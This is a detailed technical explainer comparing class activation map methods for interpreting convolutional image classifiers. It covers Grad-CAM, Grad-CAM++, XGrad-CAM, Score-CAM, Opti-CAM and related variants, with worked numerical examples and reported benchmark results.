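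The cat and dog example from the beginning, with channels for pointed ears, fur and a dog's muzzle, shows how clipping the sum differs from clipping each term first. At the bottom right, fur contributes 0.5 to "cat" and the muzzle contributes −2. The sum is −1.5, so the usual heatmap is blank there. Clipping each term first leaves the 0.5, so the "cat" heatmap marks part of the dog, even though the location as a whole doesn't support "cat". Selvaraju and colleagues said they wanted the features with a positive influence, which better describes clipping each term, but their formula shows the locations where the net influence is positive.

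The choice matters most when supporting and opposing channels respond in the same places. *CAM Back Again* (2024) examined three recent convolutional networks, making one heatmap from the positively weighted channels and another from the negatively weighted ones. In ConvNeXt and SLaK, the negatively weighted channels were often active, and in much the same places as the positively weighted ones. In RepLKNet, fewer of them were active. So evidence against a class can lie on the object. Where stronger support outweighs that evidence, the sum cancels it before the ReLU is applied, so removing the ReLU wouldn't bring it back.

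Using one coefficient for a whole map adds to this loss. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (Ralekar, Choudhary and colleagues, 2021) points out that a negative average gradient makes the entire map count against the class, with its strongest activation counting most. This happens even where the gradient itself is positive, so the sum there is more likely to fall below zero, where the ReLU discards it.

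The outer ReLU does nothing if all the activations and coefficients are non-negative, as in several later methods. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), for example, applies an earlier ReLU to the gradients when it computes the coefficients. But in some networks, a layer's activations can be negative. A negative activation times a negative coefficient gives a positive term, so dropping negative coefficients is no longer the same as clipping negative terms.

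### Where zero lies

Using a ReLU assumes that zero separates evidence for a class from evidence against it. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, showed that this dividing line is partly arbitrary in a network that ends in a softmax. Adding the same number to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so different sets of weights can describe the same classifier.

In the two-map example, adding 1.5 to the second map's weight for every class raises every class score by 1.5, because that map has a mean of 1. The probabilities stay the same. But the weight for class c changes from −1 to 0.5, and the weighted sum changes from 8, 0, −2 and −2 to 8, 0, 1 and 1. The ReLU blanked the bottom two locations before the change, but now it leaves them visible.

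Training usually limits this freedom. For any one channel, the gradients of the standard softmax loss with respect to its weights sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the channel's average weight. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls that average toward zero. A negative weight then means roughly that the channel supports this class less than it supports the average class, not necessarily that it is evidence against the class.

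Oh and Noh proposed adding a second output branch, trained with a separate binary classifier for each class, and computing the heatmap from only the branch's positive coefficients. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, this raised top-1 localization accuracy from 47.69% to 49.44% for the original class activation maps, but lowered it from 41.14% to 40.34% for Grad-CAM. Because the new branch has its own weights, its heatmaps explain the branch's output and not the softmax output used for the prediction.

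### Keeping the negative values

Selvaraju and colleagues also offered a way to see what the ReLU removes. Their "counterfactual explanation" reverses the sign of the gradients, and therefore of every coefficient, and leaves the rest of Grad-CAM unchanged. If S is the weighted sum, the usual heatmap is ReLU(S) and the counterfactual one is ReLU(−S). Together they contain everything in S:

S = ReLU(S) − ReLU(−S)

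This holds only before normalization. Scaling the two maps separately makes weak evidence against the class look as strong as strong evidence for it. The table applies the options to the two-map example.

| Location | Signed sum | After the ReLU | Counterfactual map | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
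| Bottom right | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

According to Selvaraju and colleagues, removing what a counterfactual map highlights would make the network more confident in the class. This holds exactly in this example, where setting the second map to zero raises the score from 1 to 2. In a network with more layers after the maps, the claim is only a prediction from gradients. The Grad-CAM paper illustrates it with maps for a cat and a dog but doesn't measure how often it holds.

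Taking the absolute value keeps the size of negative values but hides their sign. This can make sense when the output isn't a class score. In *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning*, Nye, Triest and colleagues (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a network that predicts an off-road vehicle's path from an overhead map of the terrain. They explained a predicted coordinate, and allowed either a ReLU or an absolute value. Terrain that lowers the coordinate affects the path as much as terrain that raises it, and there is no competing class to which it could belong. A ReLU would remove the terrain that lowers the coordinate from the map.

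Software doesn't always apply the ReLU. Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, returns signed Grad-CAM maps by default, and users must turn on the ReLU to match the published method. Two people can therefore run Grad-CAM on the same network and image and get different maps.

### Comparing heatmaps between images and classes

Even with the negative values restored, normalizing each map separately prevents comparisons between images. Yet the raw intensities can be informative. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this by making heatmaps for a network's five highest-scoring classes and rejecting any class whose map peaked below a threshold. They counted a heatmap as correct if its peak lay on the right object or if it led them to reject an absent class. Grad-CAM was right 70.58% of the time and c-MWP, a competing method, 60.30%. These figures combine both kinds of success, so they don't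 measure how reliable the peak height was by itself.

In *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024) showed that separately scaled maps can mislead. Their network distinguished cats from dogs with 99% accuracy, but the "dog" heatmap for one picture of a cat was brighter than the one for a correctly classified dog. They proposed a common scale, computed from the 10th and 90th percentiles of values across a whole dataset. It keeps negative values and compresses extreme ones smoothly instead of cutting them off.

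Li and colleagues then measured how consistently the average brightness of a map followed the class score. Across eight datasets, five of them medical, the common scale improved this consistency by 10.7% to 64.2%. For networks that end in global average pooling, some improvement is almost guaranteed, since the mean of the original signed map equals the class score apart from the bias. The result shows how much information the usual processing discards, but not whether the heatmaps mark the right places. It also doesn't isolate the ReLU's effect, because the new scale changed both the treatment of negative values and the normalization.

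Comparisons between classes have the same problem. Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *CAPE*, give the example of a dog that could be a Siberian husky or an Alaskan malamute. The ordinary maps for the two breeds look alike, and subtracting one from the other gives no meaningful result. CAPE instead assigns each location a share of the predicted probability. Let M_ij^c be the weighted sum at a location plus the bias for class c, and let s_ij be the weight of that location, with all the weights adding up to 1. The prediction is

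P^c = Σ_ij s_ij · exp(M_ij^c) / Σ_d exp(M_ij^d)

The fraction is a softmax over the classes at one location. To get the weights s_ij, CAPE averages M_ij^c across classes and applies a softmax over the locations. Every term is positive, so CAPE needs no ReLU, and the terms add up to the prediction. Subtracting the malamute map from the husky map now gives signed values, which in the example add up to the network's 1.9-point lead for the husky over the malamute.

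This requires changing the classifier, because averaging the softmax results over locations doesn't give the same answer as taking one softmax of the averaged scores. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore had to train a new output layer, either with the network or afterward to match the existing classifier. In the second case, the heatmap explains the new layer's prediction, which sometimes differs from the existing classifier's.

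CAPE also did worse than ordinary maps on common tests that reclassify an image using only its highlighted parts. Its maps highlight what separates similar classes and suppress what those classes share, such as a dog's torso. Chowdhury and colleagues made a second version that restores the shared regions, but it uses a ReLU again and its values no longer add up to the prediction.

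## How do later gradient methods change the coefficients?

Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each map with equal weight on every location, including locations where the channel detected nothing. Several later methods keep one coefficient per map but compute it differently. In the formulas below, g^k_ij is the gradient ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij and ΣA^k is the sum of all the values in map k.

### Grad-CAM++ and small objects

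Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) argued in *Grad-CAM++* that averaging the gradient over the whole map makes small objects appear fainter. In their example, three 80-location maps each contain one detected object, covering 15, 4 and 2 locations. The activation and the gradient are both 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's coefficients are therefore 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest object is less than a seventh as bright as the largest, even though the activations are equally strong. Dividing by the number of active locations instead of by 80 would make all three coefficients 1.

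Grad-CAM++ gives each location its own weight β^k_ij and ignores negative gradients:

α_k^c = Σ_ij β^k_ij ReLU(g^k_ij)

The result is still a single coefficient for the whole map. To find the weights, Chattopadhay and colleagues started from a property of the original class activation map, whose values add up to the score. They applied it to Y = exp(y^c) instead of y^c itself:

Y = Σ_k α_k^c ΣA^k

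They then substituted the formula for α_k^c, using the gradients of Y and leaving out the ReLU, and differentiated both sides twice with respect to one activation. Let Y′′ and Y′′′ be the second and third derivatives of Y with respect to that activation. If the weights are constants and the gradients at other locations don't change, the second differentiation gives

Y′′ = 2βY′′ + β·ΣA^k·Y′′′

β = Y′′ / (2Y′′ + ΣA^k·Y′′′)

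In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, y^c is linear for small changes, so each differentiation of exp(y^c) just multiplies it by g. That makes Y′′ = g²Y and Y′′′ = g³Y, and the formula simplifies to

β = g² / (2g² + g³·ΣA^k) = 1 / (2 + g·ΣA^k)

Software sets the weight to 0 where g is 0. Chattopadhay and colleagues reported better results than Grad-CAM on ImageNet and PASCAL VOC, and their method became a standard baseline.

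### Do the extra weights do anything?

When x = g·ΣA^k is small, 1/(2 + x) is approximately 1/2 − x/4. An x of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.476 and an x of −0.1 gives 0.526. If every weight is close to 1/2, the factor cancels when the heatmap is normalized, and only the average of the positive gradients remains:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ReLU(g^k_ij)

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, call this simpler method Grad-CAM+ and argue that Grad-CAM++ reduces to it in practice. They computed weights for 10,000 photographs with VGG-16 and found that the non-zero weights clustered around 1/2. For one sample image, most values of g·ΣA^k lay between −0.2 and 0.15.

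The fading example shows what this means for small objects. The table gives each coefficient relative to that of the largest object.

| Locations covered | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++, gradients of 1 | Grad-CAM++, gradients of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

With gradients of 1, g·ΣA^k is 15, 4 and 2, and the weights largely keep small objects from fading, as Chattopadhay and colleagues intended. With gradients of 0.01, g·ΣA^k is 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02, about the size that Lerma and Lucas measured, and small objects fade almost as much as they do in Grad-CAM.

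The derivation doesn't determine which case should apply. Lerma and Lucas point out that exp(λy^c) would work as well as exp(y^c) for any positive λ, but would change the weight to 1/(2 + λg·ΣA^k). Setting λ to 100 would make the last column of the table identical to the one before it, so whether the weights matter depends on an arbitrary constant.

Lerma and Lucas also reject the derivation. It starts from one equation per class, with an unknown weight for every location in every map, so there are infinitely many solutions. It also wrongly treats the weights, which depend on the activations, and the gradients at other locations as constants. The result fails even in the simplest case, a single map with one location and a score of y^c = gA. The starting equation then requires a weight of β = 1/(gA), but the formula gives 1/(2 + gA). If gA is 2, the correct weight is 0.5 and the formula gives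 0.25.

Another of their objections is weaker. The weight explodes when g·ΣA^k is close to −2, and across the 10,000 photographs it ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000. But if a layer's activations are non-negative, g·ΣA^k can be negative only where g is negative, and ReLU(g) removes those locations from the sum. Where g is positive, the weight lies between 0 and 1/2. The instability can therefore distort a heatmap only if the layer has negative activations or the software divides by exactly zero.

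To compare the heatmaps, Lerma and Lucas then darkened each photograph wherever its heatmap was weak, ran VGG-16 again and recorded the probability of the correct class. They used the 4,219 photographs that the network had classified correctly with a probability above 0.5. The table gives the average ratio of the probabilities under two methods.

| Comparison | Gradients of the logit | Gradients of the probability |
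|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ to Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM+ to Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ to Grad-CAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Most of the improvement thus comes from dropping the negative gradients. A test in the Grad-CAM++ paper supports this. When Chattopadhay and colleagues kept the negative gradients, their method did worse than Grad-CAM on 2,510 PASCAL VOC images.

Calling Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM+ "equivalent" is still too strong for single images when the gradients come from the logit, because the ratio between the two typically varied by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. This may be because most locations have small gradients, while the heatmap depends mainly on the few maps with large gradients and large activations. For those maps, g·ΣA^k isn't small.

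### The cost of using only positive gradients

Dropping negative gradients can turn a negative coefficient positive. A map with gradients of 0.3, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.2 has an average gradient of −0.1, so it counts against the class in Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM+ sets the negative gradients to zero, which raises the average to 0.075, so the map counts in favor of the class. No map can count against a class in Grad-CAM+, or in Grad-CAM++ when activations are non-negative.

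This should make it harder to tell classes apart, and Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, found a large effect. They took 100 photographs, each containing exactly two kinds of object, combined each heatmap with guided backpropagation and asked five people which class it highlighted. The five could also answer "both" or "none", which counted as wrong. Their answers were correct about 71% of the time with Grad-CAM and 31% with Grad-CAM++.

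*Integrated Grad-CAM* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of a heatmap's total brightness fell on the marked object in PASCAL VOC 2007 images, many of which show several objects. With ResNet-50, the share was 60.1% for Grad-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM++. When the network was shown only the 15% of pixels where the heatmap was brightest, the class score fell by 35.8% on average with Grad-CAM and 41.8% with Grad-CAM++, so the newer method kept less of what the network needed in this test.

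Grad-CAM++ does slightly better than Grad-CAM on ImageNet, where a heatmap rarely has to distinguish between classes. When Fu and colleagues masked the highlighted regions, the class probability fell by 49.4% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.9% with Grad-CAM. Cai criticizes Grad-CAM++ and several other methods on the grounds that finding the object is not the same as explaining the decision.

### XGrad-CAM and its two axioms

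Fu and colleagues raised a different objection to Grad-CAM, that nobody had explained why the average gradient should be the right coefficient. They started from two axioms that they thought any weighted sum should satisfy.

Sensitivity requires each map's total in the weighted sum to equal the drop in the score when that map is set to zero:

y^c − y^c(without A^k) = α_k^c ΣA^k

Conservation requires the whole weighted sum, before the ReLU, to add up to the score:

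y^c = Σ_k α_k^c ΣA^k

In general no coefficients satisfy both, because removing one map can change the effect of another. Fu and colleagues therefore looked for coefficients that come close. They proved that in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs,

y^c = Σ_k Σ_ij g^k_ij A^k_ij + ε

where ε comes from the biases of the layers after the maps. For 1,000 images and five networks, they found that ε and the interactions between maps were small on average in the last convolutional layers. Ignoring both gives the XGrad-CAM coefficient:

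α_k^c = Σ_ij (A^k_ij / ΣA^k) g^k_ij

This is an average of the gradients in which each location counts in proportion to its activation. Multiplying both sides by ΣA^k cancels the denominator:

α_k^c ΣA^k = Σ_ij g^k_ij A^k_ij

So each map's total in the weighted sum equals the sum of its gradients times its activations, and the total over all the maps equals the score minus ε. The next table shows the calculation for one 2 × 2 map, whose Grad-CAM coefficient is −0.05 and whose XGrad-CAM coefficient is (3 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.2)/4 = 0.25.

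| Location | Activation | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Grad-CAM term | XGrad-CAM term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| Top right | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Bottom left | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 1 |

Grad-CAM gives this map a negative coefficient because of gradients at two locations where the activation is zero. XGrad-CAM gives the correct total but distributes it in proportion to the activations, so the top right location receives 0.25 even though its own gradient times activation is −0.2. HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying the gradient and activation at each location.

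Fu and colleagues measured how far each method departs from the axioms on ImageNet with VGG-16, as a fraction of the score changes for sensitivity and of the score for conservation. XGrad-CAM reduced the average departure from 0.313 to 0.085 for sensitivity and from 0.303 to 0.051 for conservation. For Grad-CAM++ both figures were far above 1, and Fu and colleagues suggested that this may explain its difficulty distinguishing classes. But much of the departure could come from the scale of its coefficients. Grad-CAM++ sums over locations instead of averaging, so with weights near 1/2 and maps of 14 × 14 values, its coefficients are about 98 times the average positive gradient. Normalizing the heatmap removes that factor, so the factor can't explain why the method distinguishes classes poorly.

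XGrad-CAM meets the axioms more closely than Grad-CAM, but its heatmaps performed only slightly differently. Masking the regions it highlighted lowered the class probability by 49.1%, compared with 46.9% for Grad-CAM. People identified the class about equally often with either method, and the computing time was the same. In networks that end in global average pooling, the gradient is constant across each of the last layer's maps, so the two methods give the same heatmap there. In early layers ε is large, and the argument for XGrad-CAM's coefficient no longer holds.

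### When the gradient is zero

All of these coefficients depend on the gradient at the network's current state, which can be zero for a map that the score relies on. Suppose a map has one location with activation a, and the score is

y^c = 1 − ReLU(1 − a)

The score rises with a until both reach 1 and then stays at 1. If a is 3, the gradient is 0, even though removing the map would lower the score from 1 to 0. Because of this gradient saturation, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ give the map a coefficient of 0. XGrad-CAM does too, because ε, the part it ignores, makes up the entire score here.

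A remedy is to average the slope along a path from a baseline to the current state. As a rises from 0 to 3, the slope is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change of 3 gives 1, the map's full contribution. Integrated Gradients, an earlier method, applies this idea to pixels.

Sattarzadeh and colleagues adapted it to activation maps. Their Integrated Grad-CAM starts from a black image and brightens it in equal steps until it becomes the actual picture. At each step t, from 0 to 1, it computes new activation maps A^k(t) and new coefficients α_k^c(t), the summed gradients. The heatmap is the average over the steps:

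L^c = ∫ ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c(t) [A^k(t) − A^k(0)]) dt

This amounts to averaging Grad-CAM heatmaps for many copies of the picture at different brightness levels. Because the ReLU acts at each level before the averaging, evidence against the class at one level can't cancel evidence for it at another.

In the saturated example, if a grows in proportion to brightness, the formula gives 1/6 instead of 0. The map no longer vanishes, but it is still too faint. An unsaturated map with the same activation and a score of y^c = a would contribute 3 to the score, but the formula would give it 1.5. The heatmap values therefore differ by a factor of 9, although the true contributions differ by only a factor of 3. The formula multiplies each slope by the whole change in activation since the black image, whereas Integrated Gradients uses only the change within that step.

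The reported gains over Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC 2007 were small. Sattarzadeh and colleagues measured localization by selecting the map's brightest pixels, as many as the marked object contains, and calculating the share that fell inside the object. This share rose from 60.3% to 61.9% for ResNet-50 and from 51.7% to 55.6% for VGG-16, where Grad-CAM++ also reached 55.6%. When ResNet-50 was given only the 15% of pixels that were brightest in the map, its class score dropped by an average of 34.5%, compared with 35.8% for Grad-CAM. With 20 steps, the method took 54.8 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM. The result also depends on the baseline. If the path starts from a black image, for instance, black parts of the picture don't change along it.

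### Relevance instead of gradients

*Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) avoids gradients for two reasons. A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a map, not how much the map contributed to it. Gradients also become noisy and discontinuous as they pass back through many layers (the shattered gradient problem), so Grad-CAM works poorly at the middle layers of a deep network.

Relevance-CAM uses layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes the score itself backward and divides it among the units of each layer. If unit j has relevance R_j, each unit i that feeds into it receives a share in proportion to its activation x_i times the positive part of the connecting weight, w⁺_ij:

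R_i = Σ_j [x_i w⁺_ij / Σ_h x_h w⁺_hj] R_j

For example, if two inputs contribute 2 and 4 to a unit with a relevance of 12, they receive relevances of 4 and 8. Inputs with negative weights receive none, and the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

This rule alone distinguishes poorly between classes in the same picture. Lee and colleagues therefore start with a relevance of y^c for the target class and −y^c/(N − 1) for each of the other classes, where N is the number of classes. Relevance that a feature receives from many classes then tends to cancel. The coefficient of a map is the sum of its relevance over all locations:

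α_k^c = Σ_ij R^k_ij

Relevance-CAM's heatmap multiplies relevance by the activation, although relevance already includes the activation. Suppose two maps each have a relevance of 1, but their activations add up to 10 and 1. Relevance-CAM gives both a coefficient of 1, so the first has ten times the total brightness of the second. Dividing by ΣA^k, as XGrad-CAM does, would make the totals equal. The propagation rule also doesn't solve the saturated example, where the map affects the score only through negative weights.

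Lee and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures by showing the network only the brightest half of each. The table gives the average percentage drop in the class probability, so lower is better.

| Method | ResNet-50, early layer | ResNet-50, last layer | VGG-16, middle layer | VGG-16, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 23.1 | 85.4 | 23.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 71.2 | 22.0 | 86.8 | 23.0 |
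| Relevance-CAM | 39.0 | 21.5 | 72.3 | 22.4 |

All three methods are nearly the same in the last layer, where most people use them. The advantage appears in earlier layers and is much larger for ResNet-50 than for VGG-16. Lee and colleagues concluded that ResNet-50's early layers already hold class-specific information, which gradient-based heatmaps had failed to show.

### Smoothing and second derivatives

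Averaging is a less computationally demanding response to noisy gradients. SmoothGrad, as Pham explains, adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages the resulting maps. *Smooth Grad-CAM++* (2019) applies this smoothing to the gradients that go into the Grad-CAM++ coefficients. Smoothing evens out erratic local changes but does little for saturation. In the saturated example, the noise would have to push the activation from 3 to below 1 before any gradient appeared.

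Eshghi and colleagues describe several newer variants. Abs-CAM uses the absolute values of the gradients, and SIS-CAM squares them and refines the heatmap over several rounds. SSG-CAM uses smoothed second-order gradients, which measure how quickly the gradient changes, and automatically searches for the best layers to combine. Eshghi and colleagues present it as a way to address saturation and avoid choosing layers by hand, though it requires more computation. But second derivatives alone don't solve the saturated example, because the score is flat around an activation of 3 and its second derivative there is also 0.

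## Can coefficients be found without gradients?

Saturation is one reason to look for an alternative to gradients, since a map that the score depends on can have a gradient of zero.

In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) reported another problem, which they called false confidence. For one picture, they took three activation maps with Grad-CAM coefficients of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. For each map, they ran the network on a copy of the picture that showed only the region the map highlighted. The map with the largest coefficient, which covered the head, raised the class score the least.

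This is one picture, and the comparison isn't quite fair to Grad-CAM. The heatmap multiplies each coefficient by its map's activations, so a map with a smaller coefficient can still contribute more. The masked picture also contains everything in the region, including features that other channels detect. The two measures give different results, but the example can't show which one is right.

### Score-CAM tests each map as a mask

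Score-CAM turns this test into a way of finding the coefficients. For an image X and a class c, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on X and keep the activation maps A^k of the chosen layer.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and apply min-max scaling. The result is a mask, H^k, with values from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, pixel by pixel. The picture stays visible where the channel was active and fades elsewhere.
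4. Run the network on the masked image and subtract the class score of a baseline image X_b, which gives C_k = y^c(X·H^k) − y^c(X_b).
5. Apply a softmax across the channels, α_k^c = exp(C_k) / Σ_m exp(C_m).
6. Put these coefficients into the general form, with the original maps A^k.

No step needs a gradient, so saturation does less harm. In the saturated example, a mask that preserves the relevant region keeps the activation high and the score near 1.

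The subtraction in step 4 has no effect on the heatmap because it divides every exp(C_k) by the same number, which the softmax cancels. The TorchCAM library subtracts the score of the unmasked image, but any other baseline would give the same coefficients.

But the size of the differences between channels matters a great deal. The table gives the logit and probability scores of four made-up masked images.

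| Channel | Logit | Coefficient from logits | Probability | Coefficient from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.718 | 0.6 | 0.314 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.264 | 0.5 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.013 | 0.2 | 0.211 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.191 |

With logits, a score that is higher by 1 makes a coefficient 2.7 times as large, and a score that is higher by 5 makes it 148 times as large. If one channel in a layer of 512 scores 8 above all the others, it gets 85% of the total weight. With probabilities, no coefficient can be more than 2.7 times as large as another. If the class probability is low for every masked image, the coefficients are nearly equal and the heatmap approaches the plain average of the activation maps, which is the same for every class.

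The Score-CAM paper defines the network's output as a probability, but its algorithm uses the logit, as does TorchCAM. Wang and colleagues give an example of why they normalize the scores with a softmax. When the coefficients were raw logits, the heatmap for "tiger cat" covered both the cat and the dog in a picture. With normalized scores, the heatmap separated the two animals.

The softmax also makes every coefficient positive, so no map can count against the class. A mask depends only on where a channel is active. If A^2 is three times A^1 at every location, their masks are identical, so Score-CAM gives them the same coefficient, even if the classifier's weights for them are −1 and 1. *CAM Back Again* found that channels that count against a class are active in much the same places as those that support it. These limits also mean that Score-CAM, unlike Grad-CAM, doesn't reproduce the original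 class activation map in networks with global average pooling, where the correct weights are known.

### Results and computing cost

Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet pictures with VGG-16, using each heatmap to hide half of the pixels. The class probability fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. It rose for 30.6% of the pictures with Score-CAM and 19.6% with Grad-CAM. With RISE, which uses random masks instead of activation maps, the probability fell by an average of 47.0%, which suggests that activation maps make better masks than random ones. The test favors Score-CAM somewhat, because Score-CAM already gives larger coefficients to masks that preserve the score.

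A localization test used 500 pictures, each with a single marked object covering no more than half the image. On average, 63.7% of the total brightness in Score-CAM's heatmaps fell inside the object's bounding box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM. Randomizing the network's weights also changed Score-CAM's heatmaps, as it should.

Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, found much smaller differences between Score-CAM and Grad-CAM on the ImageNet validation set. With VGG-16, Score-CAM had an average drop of 13.5% and put 33.4% of its brightness inside the box, compared with 14.2% and 32.0% for Grad-CAM. With ResNet-50, Score-CAM had the smaller drop, but Grad-CAM put slightly more of its brightness inside the box. The large lead in localization that Wang and colleagues reported may therefore depend on their choice of pictures.

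Score-CAM's main practical drawback is speed. It needs one forward pass for each channel, which is 512 for the last layer of VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50, plus the pass that produces the maps. The passes are independent, so software can run them in batches. TorchCAM runs 32 at a time by default, which makes 64 batches for ResNet-50. In timings from *Cluster-CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2023) on a layer with 256 maps, Score-CAM took about 60 times as long as Grad-CAM. Ablation-CAM, which removes maps inside the network instead of masking the image, took about 28 times as long as Grad-CAM.

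### Masked images are unlike the training data

Images masked with soft-edged blobs differ from the ordinary photographs a network learns from. A masked image's score may fall because the mask hides evidence for the class, or because the network responds unpredictably to an unfamiliar kind of image. Score-CAM doesn't distinguish between these causes. TorchCAM multiplies the mask by the color-normalized input, in which zero stands for the average color of the training images, so the hidden parts fade to gray rather than black. The network can respond to these gray areas too.

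A penalty that lowers every masked score equally would not change the coefficients, because the softmax would cancel it as it does the baseline. But a penalty that varies with the mask can distort them. A channel that is active over most of the image leaves the picture almost intact, so it may get a high score whatever it detects. If a channel responds only to one small but decisive detail, its mask hides most of the image, and the network may no longer recognize the class. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, likewise warn that Score-CAM may emphasize regions that are highly active but irrelevant to the class.

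An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how hard masked scores are to interpret. When they kept only the marked box around the object in each ImageNet picture and hid everything else, VGG-16's confidence in the class fell by an average of 67.2%. When they hid the box and kept the background, it fell by only 44.0%. They point out that a network uses context as well as the object, which is probably part of the explanation. But cutting out a rectangle also creates sharp edges and a large blank area, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

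Some attempts to improve the masks may make the problem worse. *SS-CAM* (2020) adds random noise to each mask several times and averages the resulting scores to make the coefficients more stable. TorchCAM's version uses 35 noisy copies of each mask by default, so ResNet-50 needs 71,680 forward passes. The default noise has a standard deviation of 2, twice the range of the mask, so the masked images look mostly like static. IS-CAM, another variant in TorchCAM, averages the scores over masks of ten different strengths.

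### Fewer forward passes

Most of the faster versions of Score-CAM test fewer masks. *gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes heatmaps for CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches images to captions. Two versions of CLIP have 3,072 and 4,096 channels in their last convolutional layers, so Score-CAM is very slow on them. gScoreCAM ranks the channels by their average gradient, keeps the top 300 and runs Score-CAM on those alone. It therefore uses gradients, but only to choose the channels, not to weight them.

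Chen and colleagues report that the method is 8 to 10 times faster than Score-CAM and locates objects about as well. They also tried 300 channels chosen at random. On COCO, a collection of scenes with many objects, the boxes were correct 20.83% of the time with the highest-gradient channels and 18.55% with the random ones. On a set of ImageNet-style pictures, the localization scores were 56.61 and 55.12, respectively. Choosing by gradient helps, but most of the saving seems possible because the channels are redundant. Reducing the number of channels to 20 hurt accuracy more, lowering the COCO figure to 15.72%.

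Cluster-CAM groups similar activation maps instead. Feng and colleagues sort the maps into about six clusters with K-means, a standard grouping algorithm, average the maps in each cluster and use the averages as masks. The heatmap combines only the cluster with the highest class score and the one with the lowest:

L^c = b·A^high − (1 − b)·A^low

The user chooses b between 0 and 1. In the general form, all the maps in the best cluster share one positive coefficient, those in the worst share one negative coefficient, and the rest get zero. In a picture of a guenon, an African monkey, the best cluster covered the forehead and the worst covered the dark face. Feng and colleagues explain this by noting that a similar monkey, the langur, has a black face.

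The method ran 12 times faster than Score-CAM and had a slightly smaller average drop on ImageNet, 11.6% against 12.2%. But a masked image may score low because it shows only background with no evidence either way, so a low score doesn't mean that the region counts against the class. The heatmaps also change noticeably with the number of clusters, and Feng and colleagues found no single number that suited every image.

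Other versions are meant to improve the coefficients rather than the speed. *FD-CAM* (2022) combines Score-CAM's scores with gradients, and ScoreCAM++ is a more recent variant. Eshghi and colleagues identify heavy computation and sensitivity to the mask's design as the recurring weaknesses of gradient-free methods.

### Opti-CAM searches for the best coefficients

Score-CAM tests each map separately, but the heatmap combines them all, and a combination of individually good masks needn't be a good mask. Opti-CAM tests the combination. It treats the coefficients as unknowns and searches, for each image, for the set that gives the masked image the highest class score. It starts from a list u of one number per channel and forms a weighted average of the maps:

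S(u) = Σ_k softmax(u)_k A^k

It then enlarges S(u), scales it to the range from 0 to 1 and uses it as a mask. Writing H(u) for this mask, the search looks for

u* = the u that maximizes y^c(X·H(u))

The coefficients are α_k^c = softmax(u*)_k, where the softmax just keeps them positive and makes them add up to 1. In practice, the search does use gradients, as in Euranova's software implementation, *muppet.explainers.opti cam*. But it uses them to adjust the coefficients to raise the masked image's score, not as measures of importance.

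Earlier methods searched for the value of every pixel in a mask and needed extra penalties to keep the mask smooth. For a 224 × 224 image, that means finding 50,176 values. Opti-CAM with VGG-16 finds 512 weights, and every mask it can produce is a weighted combination of existing activation maps.

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for ResNet-50. Insertion adds pixels to the image and deletion removes them, starting with the brightest in the heatmap, and both measure the network's confidence as the pixels change. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

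| Measure | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Opti-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in confidence (%) | 12.2 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Images where confidence rose (%) | 44.4 | 56.7 | 92.8 |
| Insertion | 66.3 | 65.7 | 62.0 |
| Deletion | 14.7 | 16.3 | 19.7 |
| Brightness inside the object's box (%) | 33.3 | 32.4 | 30.5 |

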